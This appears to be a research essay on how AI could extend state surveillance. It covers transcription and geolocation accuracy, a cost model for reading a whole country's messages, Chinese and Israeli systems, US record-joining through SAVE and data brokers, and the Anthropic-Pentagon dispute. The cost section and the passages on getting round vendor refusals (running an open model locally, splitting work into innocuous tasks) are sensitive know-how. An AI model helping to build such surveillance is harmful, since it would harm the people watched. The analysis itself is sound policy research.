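The most worrying errors are transcriptions that look correct but aren't. *Democratizing the medieval English legal tradition* (2026) tested models on old court records. Gemini 3 Pro transcribed some cases well and failed completely on others, and its accuracy varied between attempts at the same case. Grok 4.1 produced a transcription that had nothing to do with the manuscript. A clerk who can't read a page usually leaves a gap, but a model may fill it with a plausible name. Someone who has just captured an archive and doesn't know the people in it would struggle to notice. Models are improving quickly, however. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the previous version, couldn't produce a reasonable transcription of any of these records.

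*Pinpoint* (2026) tests how well programs can work out where a photograph was taken, using a large set of street-level pictures from around the world. A standard program for this test named the right country for 68 percent of them, the right region for 39 percent and the right city for 6 percent. The paper's new method improved on the best earlier one by 2 to 4 percentage points at each level. Finding the city from an ordinary stretch of road remains hard, although police who already know the city have far fewer places to consider.

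Test pictures may also be easier to locate than the pictures police care about. *Where on Earth?* (2025) uses only material whose location someone had publicly revealed, which leaves out every scene that nobody could identify. But it removes the hidden data that cameras attach to a file, and police who seize a phone may find the location there.

Satellite images can cover places where nobody fills in forms or posts anything online. In *Using publicly available satellite imagery and deep learning to understand economic well-being in Africa*, Yeh, Perez and colleagues (2020) trained a model on household surveys and images of about 20,000 African villages. In countries it had not trained on, its estimates explained about 70 percent of the variation in village wealth. The typical error was still a little over half as large as the typical gap between a village's wealth and the average.

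A state can collect this information without asking anyone, as French assessors did when they counted windows from the street. It could use the information to decide which valley is worth taxing or to see where a settlement has grown. Buildings are easier to detect than wealth because their roofs are visible, as they were in the aerial photographs used to make Madina's tax map, but images of roofs don't identify who owes the tax.

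### The cost of reading a whole country's messages

If 100 million people each produce 3,000 tokens of text a day, the total is 300 billion tokens. Tokens are the fragments into which a model divides text, and 3,000 of them make about 2,250 English words. Reading a day's text once would cost $21,000 at $0.07 per million tokens, a plausible price for a small model, and $600,000 at $2 per million, which is closer to the price of a more capable one.

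The cost of reading does not include most of the work. The table adds some other tasks, with assumed prices to show which matter most.

| Task | Assumption | Cost per day |
|---|---|---|
| Read all text with a small model | $0.07 per million tokens | $21,000 |
| Read all text with a larger model | $2 per million tokens | $600,000 |
| Write a 100-token summary for each person | $10 per million tokens | $100,000 |
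| Transcribe 15 minutes of speech per person | $0.10 per hour | $2.5 million |
| Have people check 1% of the summaries | 5 minutes each, $100 per eight-hour day | $1.04 million |

With the larger model, these tasks would cost about $4.2 million a day, or roughly $15 per person per year. A rich country could easily afford this, while a poor one might limit the system to its capital. The checking alone would occupy more than 10,000 people, so even a heavily automated system would need a large staff that the ruler could trust. Without these people, he would have to act on lists that contain many innocent people for every plotter.

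Text is cheaper to store than speech or video. A day's text would take up about 1.2 terabytes, which fits on one ordinary hard drive. The speech would need around 150 times as much space even when heavily compressed, and video would need far more.

Linking the results to people's identities costs extra. Lermen and colleagues spent between $1 and $4 per profile to have a model search the web for the person's identity, and Chen and colleagues spent less than $3. At $1 to $4 each, searching once for all 100 million people would cost $100 million to $400 million, compared with $219 million for a year of reading at the higher price. A state with its own registers might pay less, since it wouldn't have to search the open web.

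It could also cut the cost of reading to $27,000 a day by using the small model to read everything and passing only the most suspicious 1 percent to the larger one. But messages that the small model missed would never reach the larger one, so careful plotters would have to fool only the weaker system.

None of these figures includes the cost of getting the messages. If only the sender's and recipient's phones can decrypt a message, the state has to seize one of the phones, install software on one, or persuade someone to hand over a copy of the message. How hard that is depends more on law and force than on the price of tokens.

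The companies that supply the models could also refuse to help. In the tests by Chen and colleagues, GPT-4o declined to profile 30 percent of the people, but Gemini 2.5 Pro declined only 3 percent. Lermen and colleagues doubt that refusals can prevent this kind of use, because each part of the work looks like ordinary summarizing, searching or ranking. A government can also avoid the companies by buying its own hardware and running a freely downloadable model on it, so that it doesn't have to send its citizens' letters to a foreign firm.

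## Surveillance systems in use under authoritarian and military rule

Police forces and armies already use systems that combine and analyze records on whole populations, but they rarely publish how well these systems work. Outsiders can often find out that a system exists, what the authorities bought, and what they said it was for. Leaked software and lists of prisoners reveal some of the results. But nobody can observe how many protests or arrests there would have been without the system, so researchers have to estimate this by comparing places that got it at different times.

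The amount of data a system collects is a poor guide to its usefulness. Ball (2026), in *We're sleepwalking into an AI surveillance dystopia*, recalls that after Edward Snowden's leaks the US National Security Agency struggled to show that its mass collection had achieved anything. Its one clear success was detecting an $8,500 donation to the Somali group al-Shabab. Ball thinks the agency collected more than it could analyse and that AI has now removed this limit. He supports this with a scenario and interviews, not measured results.

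### How Chinese police build a file on each person

China's police began linking their records long before language models existed. The Ministry of Public Security proposed the Golden Shield Project in 1998, and *To Repress or to Co-opt?* (Xu 2020) describes how it works. Each local platform has a database of every resident's photograph, identity number, address and household, connected to similar databases across the country. Another database lists people whom the police consider a threat to stability. Terminals in hotels, internet cafés, stations and airports read identity cards and report where the holder is. If someone on the list who has petitioned against local officials books a train to Beijing, the system alerts their local police, who send officers to stop the journey.

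The identity number makes most of these records easy to join. A hotel scan and a train ticket carry the same number, so there is no need to work out whether two similar names belong to one person. Online posts and camera images take more work to link. The police trace a post through its internet address and then look up the person in the population database. To identify a face in the street, a program compares it with the photographs on file, and may match it to the wrong one.

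The best-documented system is the Integrated Joint Operations Platform in Xinjiang, a region in north-western China with about 13 million Uyghurs and other Turkic Muslims. Human Rights Watch (2019) obtained the mobile app that officials use to communicate with the platform, and worked with the German security firm Cure53 for 14 months to reverse-engineer it and learn what officials were asked to record and investigate. According to SecurityWeek, the platform gathers data from facial-recognition cameras, devices that detect nearby phones, checkpoints, bank records and visits to people's homes.

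The platform flags people who use a phone registered to someone else, consume more electricity than normal or leave their home area without permission. Officials then investigate and record their findings in the app. Human Rights Watch reports that the authorities detain some of those flagged and send them to political education camps. Most of the platform's checks need no AI, because a program can test a meter reading or a phone number against a fixed rule.

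The app also prompts officials to investigate people who have stopped using smartphones, so giving up a phone to avoid leaving traces may attract attention. This works only where nearly everyone has a phone, since otherwise the app would flag many people who never owned one.

The app shows what officials had to look for, but not how often their suspicions were right or how many detainees they would have arrested without it. Experts cited by the United Nations estimated that the camps held as many as a million people. A government willing to detain people on that scale doesn't need an accurate list, but it needs many officials to visit homes and staff checkpoints. In *Xi Jinping's Surveillance State*, Deng, Demes and Chen describe Chinese surveillance more generally as a merger of digital technology with grassroots organizations.

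### Language models in policing and censorship

*The party's AI* (Ryan, Allen and colleagues, 2025), a more recent report for the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, describes a wider use of AI, with the Chinese government deploying it throughout criminal justice, from policing to the courts. The researchers also tested how Chinese language models respond to 200 images likely to trigger censorship, and found that the models and the services around them censor images as well as text. This is the report's firmest evidence because other researchers can repeat the test, whereas claims about police systems are harder to check from outside. The Human Rights Foundation, which campaigns against authoritarian governments, says in *HRF-Sponsored Research on AI and China Featured in The Washington Post* (2025) that it supported the research, which is another reason to check the findings independently.

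Censorship is also a simpler task for a machine than policing. According to StratNews Global's *China Turns AI Into Global Control Machinery*, AI systems in China scan and delete online content within seconds. To delete a post, a program has to recognize its subject but doesn't have to identify its author. Fast censorship is therefore evidence of large-scale machine reading but not of record linkage.

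Official statements and contracts mainly show what the authorities want. The Politburo, the Communist Party's senior leadership, embraced AI as a tool of internet control at a study session in November 2025, according to the European Values Center's *China Cyberspace Powered by AI*. Contracts are more specific. In August 2018 a city police department in Heilongjiang province ordered a facial-recognition system that had to cover at least 30 million people, far more than live in any of the province's cities. The contract shows how large a database the police wanted, but not whether the system could correctly match a face to it.

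AI companies sometimes see surveillance projects at an early stage. In February 2025, OpenAI described accounts that used ChatGPT to debug code and write sales pitches for a tool to monitor social media for protests in Western countries. In October, it reported that a user apparently connected to the Chinese government had asked ChatGPT for help with a proposal for a system to compare Uyghurs' travel bookings with police records. The proposed system may never have been built, and the sales pitches may exaggerate what the tool could do. But AI companies see only how people use their own services, so they would miss a police force that runs its own model.

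### Arresting opponents instead of paying everyone

Xu mainly studies how surveillance changes government spending. In Xu's theory, a ruler can't tell determined opponents from people who are merely dissatisfied. He can keep the dissatisfied from joining protests by providing pensions and clinics, but he has to provide them for everyone. If surveillance identifies the determined opponents, he can arrest them and spend less on everyone else. Xu expects this mainly in stable dictatorships that don't depend on income such as oil revenue.

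China introduced the Golden Shield in stages, so Xu could compare counties that got it earlier with those that got it later. About 40 of China's prefectures, which are groups of counties, had completed the first phase by 2005. Xu compared spending on police, prosecutors and courts there with spending elsewhere, using data from 1994 to 2007. The central government paid for most of the Golden Shield, so its cost isn't in these figures. The second phase added street cameras in 660 pilot counties between 2008 and 2012. For this phase, Xu used records of 4,531 detentions between 2006 and 2017 from a US congressional commission's database of political prisoners.

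The table gives estimates from two methods. The first compares how the two groups of counties changed over time. The second also accounts for each county's level in the previous year, in case counties that were already more repressive got the system earlier. Xu treats the results as upper and lower limits on the true effect. The two estimates for prisoners are close unless the sample leaves out Beijing, Tibet and Xinjiang.

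| Outcome | Comparison of changes | Allowing for the previous year |
|---|---|---|
| Public security spending | +11.6% | +3.6% |
| Political prisoners per county per year | +0.10 | +0.08 |
| The same, without Beijing, Tibet and Xinjiang | +0.11 | +0.04 |

The average county detained 0.13 political prisoners a year, or about one every eight years, so an extra 0.1 is a large increase. The database relies on lists compiled by human rights groups, so it leaves out people they never heard about. The gap between pilot counties and the rest had closed by 2017. Xu suggests that the police may already have arrested most dissidents, or that people may have learned to hide, but there isn't enough data to determine which.

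The evidence on welfare is weaker. Counties that had completed the first phase spent about 29 million yuan more on security than the comparison predicts, 31 million less on welfare and 10 million less on agriculture. Their welfare spending still grew, but more slowly than elsewhere. Xu notes that the shortfall was larger than the extra security spending, so a fixed budget can't fully explain it. But large, rich counties influence estimates in yuan more than estimates in percentages, and education spending didn't clearly change.

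After the second phase, pilot counties had 2.4 percent fewer hospital beds than expected from the comparison, but no clear difference in the number of welfare centres or pupils. They also produced 4.7 percent less grain, which Xu counts as a sign of reduced government support for farming. The counties chosen for street cameras may instead have been losing farmland to construction faster than others. The study supports Dragu and Lupu's prediction that better technology leads to more preventive repression, but its evidence that repression replaced welfare is less convincing.

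A government can also punish opponents without arresting them if it has a list of their names and officials willing to use it. Xu cites research on Venezuela, where Hugo Chávez's government obtained the names of several million voters who had tried to remove him from office in 2004. It distributed the list to officials in an easy-to-use program called Maisanta. The earnings of people identified as his opponents then fell by 5 percent, and their employment rate fell by 1.3 percentage points.

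### Facial recognition and later protests

In *AI-tocracy*, Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023) examine whether unrest leads Chinese police to buy facial recognition and whether the technology then reduces unrest. They identified 9,267 protests, demands and threats in news reports between 2014 and 2020. They also searched almost 3 million government contracts and found 28,023 that police and other security bodies had signed with facial-recognition companies.

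Prefecture police bought more facial recognition technology in the three months after unrest. An increase of about 18 unrest events, or one standard deviation, led to roughly 0.7 more contracts in the next quarter, compared with an average of 1.7. The police also bought more surveillance cameras. A year after buying the technology, they hired fewer people and gave more of their new recruits desk jobs.

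Finding out whether the purchases worked is harder. Police buy the technology where they expect trouble, so a simple comparison might make it look as if facial recognition caused protests. Beraja and colleagues got around this problem by using the weather, which is unrelated to what the police have bought. A thunderstorm can keep people at home on a day when others are protesting elsewhere in the country. Beraja and colleagues compared how much more unrest there was in good weather than in bad weather in prefectures with different amounts of facial recognition.

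Favourable weather increased unrest less where the police had bought more facial recognition technology. A one-standard-deviation increase in purchases reduced the weather's effect by about a quarter, with a 95 percent range from roughly zero to a half. Cameras alone made no detectable difference, but facial recognition had a larger effect where the police had also bought many cameras.

Unlike the weather, where the technology was bought was up to the police, and prefectures that bought more may also have had more capable officials. To test whether this explained the effect of police purchases, Beraja and colleagues looked at facial recognition bought by other public bodies, such as hospitals and schools, and found no clear effect on unrest. The estimates are too imprecise to settle the matter. A rough calculation from their standard errors suggests that the difference between the effects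 of police and other purchases could be due to chance.

Beraja and colleagues don't claim that China's political stability depends mainly on AI. Most local unrest also falls far short of an attempt to replace the government. The contracts in the study date from 2013 to 2019, before the police could use today's language models, so it can't show what using them to read messages would add.

The purchases helped the technology spread. Two years after a company's first security contract in a prefecture with recent unrest, it had produced about 49 percent more software than expected, including products for private customers. Such companies also became three times as likely to start exporting, so other governments may be able to buy technology that Chinese police helped develop.

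### Reading the calls of an occupied population

Unlike most Chinese police, many officers in an occupying army can't understand the language of the people they rule. +972 Magazine's *Israel developing ChatGPT-like tool that weaponizes surveillance of Palestinians*, part of a joint investigation with the Hebrew news site Local Call and the Guardian, describes how Israeli military intelligence has used AI to deal with this. Its signals intelligence unit, Unit 8200, already has small language models that transcribe Palestinians' calls, translate them into Hebrew and search them for keywords. Two intelligence sources said the army uses these models to find people who express anger at the occupation or a wish to attack Israelis.

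Software now translates intercepted conversations for commanders in the West Bank, who can read them without knowing Arabic or waiting for the unit's language centres. The commanders depend on the software's translation, but they no longer need a translator to choose what they see. One source said a division commander sometimes simply "wants 100 arrests per month in his area".

Sources told the investigation that the models had made arrests significantly more frequent, but the report gives no figures to check this. The war that began in October 2023 could also have increased arrests. The testimony is better evidence of how the army uses the models than of how many arrests they caused.

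The unit was also building a much larger model to answer questions about particular people. Existing models handled formal Arabic but not the dialects that Palestinians speak, and OpenAI refused to give the unit direct access to its model. After the war began, reservists from technology companies helped the unit build its own. The unit trained it on about 100 billion words of Arabic, partly from intercepted conversations. Even calls with no intelligence value, such as one about where to meet after school, helped the model learn the dialect, so mass recording improved the army's ability to interpret what it had recorded. The model was still in training in the second half of 2024, and the investigation couldn't establish whether the army had started using it.

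The army declined to answer specific questions, but said that professionals lead a rigorous process to make its intelligence as accurate as possible. Intelligence sources thought accuracy mattered less in the West Bank than the number of arrests. Under administrative detention, the army can hold a Palestinian for six months at a time without charge, and several sources said that a vague suspicion is often enough. +972 Magazine had also reported that the army used a program called Lavender to list tens of thousands of people in Gaza as targets for bombing, although it knew that the program had wrongly identified about 10 percent of them as militants.

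### When a supplier withdraws

In August 2025 the same three outlets reported that Unit 8200 had been storing recordings of Palestinians' calls on Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. Arab News' *Microsoft terminates Israel's access to technology it used for mass surveillance* says the recordings covered millions of calls made since 2022. The American Israelite's *Microsoft cuts off Israeli military unit over mass surveillance allegations* cites the Guardian's estimate that they took up as much as 8,000 terabytes.

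Microsoft's terms of service forbid mass surveillance of civilians, so it hired a law firm to investigate. In September, the company's president told staff in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* (Smith, 2025) that Microsoft had disabled some of the unit's storage and AI services. The investigators had found evidence supporting parts of the reporting, including the Israeli defence ministry's use of storage in the Netherlands. They had examined only Microsoft's own business records, because the company doesn't open its customers' files in such investigations. Some news reports said that Microsoft had confirmed the surveillance programme, but Smith had not confirmed it.

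Smith acknowledged that the journalists' sources had information that Microsoft couldn't access. A supplier that promises not to look at its customers' data may therefore not learn how they use its service until someone else finds out. In this case the reported storage had gone on for about three years.

Microsoft's refusal may not have interrupted the surveillance for long. Microsoft's *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up* says that, according to public reports, the ministry planned to move the data to a competing cloud service. Microsoft still sells the ministry other cloud and AI services, including translation. A foreign supplier could cause more trouble for coup-makers by cutting off access in the first days, when they would need it most. But if they had time to copy the data, they would only need to find another supplier.

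### Rulers in office and outsiders

The Chinese police and the Israeli army already controlled the places where they built these systems. They could require people to show identity cards or intercept their calls, and they had officers ready to act on the results. Someone who seized such a system would need staff to keep it running. The Israeli army had to recruit specialists from technology companies to build its large model, and a new ruler might struggle to replace them if they left.

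Surveillance may protect an incumbent from a coup. Xu suggests, but leaves for future research, that rulers who can stop protests before they begin depend less on soldiers to suppress them, which gives the army less opportunity to take over. The argument holds only if the people who run the surveillance system are loyal enough not to hide a plot from the ruler.

Xu lists Syria among the countries using digital surveillance against their own citizens. Rebels nevertheless overthrew Bashar al-Assad in December 2024, after his army collapsed. They took over the government of a heavily watched society, but nobody has shown that they rule through the surveillance systems he left behind. Myanmar and Afghanistan don't provide a clear example of outsiders doing this either, because Myanmar's generals were already insiders and the Taliban's use of captured biometric systems is poorly documented.

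## The joining of government and commercial records in the United States

Police in China can join a hotel scan to a train ticket because both carry the same identity number. The United States has no national population register, and since 1974 a law has limited how federal agencies may share their files. In 2025 the government began to combine many of those files anyway, which tests how well law can keep records separate.

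### The Privacy Act and separate files

Congress passed the Privacy Act in December 1974, four months after President Nixon resigned over Watergate. Under the Act, agencies generally may not give a record about a person to another agency without that person's written consent. Agencies must publish a notice describing each system of records and how they use the records in it. They also may not keep records of how people exercise rights such as free speech, unless a statute allows it or the records are relevant to authorized law enforcement.

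The Privacy Act has many exceptions. An agency can share records for a "routine use" by publishing a notice, as long as the use is compatible with the reason it collected the data. The Act covers citizens and permanent residents but not other immigrants. In 1988 Congress added rules for computer matching, which compares two agencies' files automatically. Before an agency cuts off someone's benefits because of a match, it must normally verify the result and let the person contest it. Tax returns have had separate, stricter protection since 1976.

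These rules restrict what officials may do, but they don't make joining the records technically difficult. Most of the important files contain Social Security numbers, and nearly all the agencies that hold them answer to the same president.

### Combining the files since 2025

In March 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to remove barriers to sharing unclassified records, on the grounds that "information silos" hid waste and fraud. The Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a cost-cutting office he had set up, sought access to databases across the government. In June the Supreme Court let DOGE staff use Social Security records while a lawsuit continued.

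In April 2025 the tax agency agreed to share taxpayers' addresses with immigration authorities. Immigration officials asked for the addresses of about 1.28 million people and received about 47,000. In November a federal judge found that the sharing broke the tax confidentiality law and blocked further transfers. The litigation continued into 2026.

Courts also limited the sharing of benefits data. When the health department gave immigration authorities records of people enrolled in Medicaid, the health programme for people on low incomes, twenty states sued. A judge first blocked the use of those states' data, then allowed immigration officials to have basic details such as addresses but not medical records. The agriculture department demanded that states hand over the names and Social Security numbers of people who received food aid. More than twenty states refused, and in October 2025 a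 judge stopped the department from withholding their funding.

The best-documented case is SAVE (Systematic Alien Verification for Entitlements), a system about forty years old that officials used to check, one person at a time, whether immigrants qualified for benefits. In 2025 the Department of Homeland Security, with DOGE's help, linked SAVE to Social Security records, added citizens born in the United States and made it possible to check whole lists at once. A state can now check a person with only a name, a date of birth and the last four digits of a Social Security number (NPR, *Trump's SAVE tool is looking for noncitizen voters*, 2025), which is little more than Tammes needed to match names on the Amsterdam list.

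The department encouraged states to upload their entire voter rolls. It linked the Social Security data in May 2025 but didn't publish an updated privacy assessment until 31 October. Biometric Update's *Rapid expansion of DHS’s citizenship database raises new election concerns* reports that the assessment lets the department share uploaded records internally for law enforcement and intelligence. A state that only wanted to check its voters' citizenship may therefore have given the federal government a list it can use for other purposes.

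In June 2026 a federal judge, Sparkle Sooknanan, ruled that the overhaul of SAVE was unlawful and blocked the new version. She wrote that agencies had "haphazardly combined and repurposed" the data of millions of Americans, including citizenship data they knew was unreliable. By April, states had run more than 60 million voters' records through the system, according to NPR's *A federal judge finds a Trump data system to verify voters* (2026).

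On 25 September the Supreme Court lifted the block while the case continues, with three justices dissenting. Texas Public Radio's *The Supreme Court revives a controversial data system for citizenship checks* (2026) explains that federal law bans states from systematically removing voters in the 90 days before a federal election but allows inquiries about individuals. The majority thought the block had prevented the government from helping with those inquiries. The Court didn't decide whether the overhaul was legal.

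The ruling also allows the administration to resume compiling the lists of each state's adult citizens that Trump ordered in March 2026. Together, these lists would come close to a national population register, which the United States has never had.

### Citizens flagged as noncitizens

By April 2026, SAVE had flagged 21,000 of the 60 million voters, or about 0.035 percent, as potential noncitizens. In Texas it flagged 2,724 of more than 18 million. One of them was Anthony Nel, who was born in South Africa and had become a US citizen as a teenager more than a decade earlier. His county gave him 30 days to prove his citizenship or lose his registration, although he had a US passport.

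Nobody has published how many of the 21,000 are citizens. *US Citizens 'Could Lose Their Right to Vote'*, an article on the progressive news site Common Dreams, says investigations in Missouri and Texas found that the system had wrongly flagged hundreds of eligible voters, many of them born abroad and later naturalized. The Social Security Administration has no reason to update someone's citizenship if it doesn't affect their benefits, so its records can be years out of date.

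Noncitizens on the rolls are rare, so even a very low error rate matters. If SAVE wrongly flagged only one citizen in 10,000, it would flag about 6,000 citizens among 60 million voters, more than a quarter of the 21,000. The errors also fall mainly on naturalized citizens.

What happens to flagged people depends on the state. Human Rights Watch's *US* (2026), published days before the November midterm elections, reports that Utah couldn't verify the citizenship of more than 5,000 voters and wrote to them for proof. Over 4,000 didn't reply, and Utah sent them ballots for federal races only. Many recipients of the letters were older people who hadn't needed to show documents when they registered. North Carolina sent letters to nearly 1,400 flagged voters two days before early voting began. These figures measure how many people had to deal with the check, not how many it got wrong, because failing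 to answer a letter isn't evidence of being a noncitizen.

The government calls SAVE secure and reliable and says it gives states an easy way to enforce the existing ban on noncitizen voting. Over 99.9 percent of the voters it checked weren't flagged, and states didn't have to ask them for papers. The system can also find registered voters who have died. In Louisiana, however, it found only 390 suspected noncitizens among 2.9 million voters, and 79 of the 390 had voted at least once over several decades. The state's top election official conceded that some of the 390 could be errors.

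The case for joining data is stronger where money is involved. The Government Accountability Office, which audits spending for Congress, estimated in 2024 that fraud costs the federal government between $233 billion and $521 billion a year. Comparing files can reveal payments to dead people or duplicate claims, and it can spare honest applicants from giving the same information twice. Nobody knows how much of the fraud this would stop. The 1988 matching rules show that the government can compare benefits files without treating every match as proof.

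### Records the government can buy

Agencies can also buy records from data brokers without asking another agency or a court. These companies gather information from phone apps, websites, credit bureaus and public records, then sell profiles of individuals. A brief that two civil liberties groups, the ACLU and CDT, filed with their *Unopposed Motion of the American Civil Liberties Union* (2026) collects evidence that federal agencies are major customers.

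The Defense Intelligence Agency acknowledged in January 2021 that it had been buying location data from American smartphones for two and a half years. Its staff needed only internal approval to search the data. Other military bodies bought internet traffic records that can show which websites people visit. A company called X-Mode paid developers to put its code in their apps, including a Muslim prayer app and a weather app. It sold the resulting location data to military customers.

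In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court held that the government needed a warrant to obtain seven days of a phone's location history from the phone company. The Defense Intelligence Agency considers this a narrow ruling that doesn't apply to purchases. The Stored Communications Act of 1986 limits what communications companies may give the government but doesn't cover data brokers. An agency may therefore buy from a broker the kind of record it would need a warrant to demand from a phone company. In April 2024 the House of Representatives passed a bill to close this gap, but the Senate didn't pass it.

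Location data often come without names, so someone has to work out who owns each phone. If a phone spends its nights at one house and its weekdays at a school, a property register and a staff list may be enough to identify the owner. If this took an analyst half an hour per phone, identifying 100 million owners would keep nearly 28,000 analysts working full time for a year. A simple program can handle the easy cases. Language models could also use evidence that has no common format, such as a social media post about a new job.

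The two groups argue that AI could combine location, browsing and social media data into a detailed picture of everyone's life. They don't measure how often the AI would identify the right person, but they cite systems already in use. One is a border agency program that analyses drivers' travel patterns and picks out vehicles for agents to stop. The groups also count at least 12 people whom police wrongly arrested after face recognition misidentified them.

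### Anthropic and the Department of War

Anthropic, which develops the Claude language models, tried to keep its products out of such surveillance by contract. According to undisputed facts in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), American defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024, and Anthropic's terms for the Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War, always banned mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The terms allowed many other uses, including offensive cyber operations.

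In autumn 2025 the department asked Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses" instead. On 9 January 2026 the Secretary of War, Pete Hegseth, ordered that every department contract for AI services include this clause. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. At a meeting on 24 February, Hegseth gave the company three days to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, which would cut it off from defence work, or he might use emergency production powers to force it to supply Claude without restrictions.

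Anthropic's chief executive refused publicly on 26 February. Amodei (2026), in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, supported lawful foreign intelligence work but argued that AI-driven mass surveillance at home is legal only where the law hasn't caught up with AI. He gave the example of data the government can buy without a warrant, and wrote that AI can assemble "scattered, individually innocuous data into a comprehensive picture of any person's life". The company's limit may be narrower than it sounds, because ACLU and CDT cite reporting that Anthropic hadn't objected to the use of Claude on communications collected under foreign surveillance law, which include many Americans' messages.

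Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell said the department had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which he said was illegal, according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*. The Pentagon mainly objected to a supplier having a say in military decisions. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, a statement for a think tank that supports this position, argues that armed forces can't plan around an essential product if the seller reserves control over its lawful uses. This is a serious argument because voters can remove a president but not the head of an AI company.

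The two sides seem to agree that mass surveillance of Americans is wrong, but they may define it differently. An official who thinks buying records isn't legally surveillance could reject mass surveillance and still have AI analyse purchased location data on millions of people.

Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI reached an agreement with the Pentagon hours after the government acted against Anthropic. OpenAI agreed to let the Pentagon use its technology for all lawful purposes, but said that the agreement ruled out mass domestic surveillance and left OpenAI's technical safeguards in place. After critics objected that the law permits too much, the two sides added wording against the intentional surveillance of Americans, including with commercially acquired data, which covers Amodei's example. But ACLU and CDT point out that agencies have long treated the collection of Americans' data as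 unintentional when the official targets were foreigners, so the effect of the new wording largely depends on how the Pentagon interprets "intentional".

On 27 February, more than an hour before Hegseth's deadline, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth formally designated the company a supply chain risk on 3 March, and the department ordered its staff to remove Claude within 180 days. Anthropic sued in two courts because the government had relied on two statutes.

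In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled on 27 August that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism. She set aside the designation under the first statute, which concerns sabotage by an adversary, but said the department was free to choose another supplier.

The federal appeals court in Washington reached the opposite result on 25 September, the day of the Supreme Court's ruling on SAVE. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains that the second statute covers the risk that "any person" might "manipulate" a product. The court held, two to one, that training a model to refuse certain tasks counts as manipulation, whatever the motive. MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* reports that the dissenting judge thought Congress had meant threats such as foreign sabotage, not an American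 company that openly builds in safety restrictions.

The courts also described Anthropic's control over its product differently. Lin found that Anthropic couldn't technically enforce its usage policy on the department and couldn't directly see how the department used Claude. The appeals court thought Anthropic could enforce its terms by training the model to refuse. Both may be right, because a company can train refusals into a model before delivery and still have no access to it afterwards. But a company that doesn't build in refusals has to rely on the customer's good faith to follow terms it can't enforce, and building them in may be grounds for excluding the company.

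On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that the court would agree to rehear the case, because it had reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

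### What would survive a new president

A new president takes over the agencies, their databases and their contracts with data brokers on the first day, so gaining control of them is no obstacle to capture. Protection therefore depends on limits that a president can't remove alone.

Separate custody of records within the federal government can end quickly. Homeland Security linked SAVE to Social Security records about two months after Trump's orders of March 2025. A later president could separate the systems again, but the voter lists would remain unless someone deleted them, which is the ratchet that Alston and Carugati describe.

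State governments are a stronger obstacle because governors and state election officials don't answer to the president. The states that refused to hand over food aid records kept them, at least while the court order lasted. But a state can withhold only its own records, and the federal government already has the tax and Social Security files of the state's residents. Many states also willingly uploaded their voter rolls to SAVE. Resistance is likely to be weakest in states whose leaders support the president.

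Federal judges serve for life, so they too remain when the president changes. But in the SAVE case, the first ruling against the system came about a year after the Social Security link, and the block lasted only three months. Courts have even less control over secret purchases, since people who don't know an agency has bought their data can't easily sue. When people sue over surveillance, the government often argues that they can't show it watched them, or that the case would reveal state secrets. Court orders also work only if the executive obeys them, which a captor may not do.

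Company terms would probably fail first. The Pentagon had a new agreement with OpenAI within hours. If Anthropic wins its case, the government will have to stop punishing it but can still buy from a supplier that accepts the government's terms. If Anthropic loses, other companies will have more reason to give in. In MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*, 17 former officials warn that the ruling would let "this and future administrations" punish any company that falls out of favour. A law requiring a warrant to buy Americans' data would last longer than a contract, because a president would need Congress to repeal it.

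Limited competence also protects people, but not reliably. SAVE's mistakes would hinder a captor who needed to know exactly who was a citizen, but they would matter much less to one who wanted a pretext for removing people from the voter rolls, especially if he distrusted naturalized citizens anyway. Keeping the citizenship records up to date would spare people like Nel, but it would also make the system more useful to whoever controls it next.

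## Cash, informal work and digital payments

Federal agencies can combine or buy only records that exist, and a cash purchase usually leaves no record that names the buyer. Cash therefore protects people from tax collectors today much as root crops protected Scott's hill farmers. Paying by card or phone creates such a record. It also lets someone outside the shop block the payment, so the same system can be used both to monitor people and to enforce rules against them.

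### One purchase, four ways to pay

If a woman buys €30 of poster paint in a stationery shop with cash, only the shopkeeper can refuse the sale. He sees her face, and his till may record the paint but not her name, which the tax office doesn't learn either. Her bank knows that she withdrew money on Tuesday, but not where she spent it.

If a woman buys paint by card, her bank learns the shop's name, the amount and the time. The card network and the shop's payment company see the card number, the shop and the amount. They don't normally see what she bought, because that record stays in the shop's till, although a loyalty card could connect the paint to her name. Her bank, the network and the payment company can each block the sale.

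The term "mobile wallet" covers two kinds of service. Apple Pay and similar services give the shop a substitute for the customer's card number, so her bank learns as much as it would from a card payment. With M-Pesa in Kenya or Alipay in China, the company runs the account itself. It can see both the payer and the recipient and can suspend either of them. If the customer ordered through the company's app, it also knows what she bought.

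A central bank digital currency is electronic money that, like a banknote, is a direct claim on the central bank. Who can see a purchase depends on the currency's design. In China's version, the e-CNY, the most basic wallet has low spending limits and requires only a phone number, while wallets with higher limits require identification. Chinese officials call this "controllable anonymity". But Chinese phone numbers are registered to real names, so anyone with access to both the wallet records and the phone records can identify the user by matching them.

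The planned digital euro would have an online version that works through accounts and an offline version that stores money on a device, according to Europe Sun's *European Parliament committee approves digital euro legislation*. The European Central Bank says that only the payer and payee would know the details of an offline payment.

| Method | Who outside the shop can link the buyer to the purchase | Who can block it |
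|---|---|---|
| Cash | Usually nobody | The shop |
| Card | The buyer's bank | The bank, the card network, the shop's payment company |
| Account run by a phone or app company | The company | The company |
| Digital euro, online (planned) | The buyer's bank or payment provider | The bank or provider |
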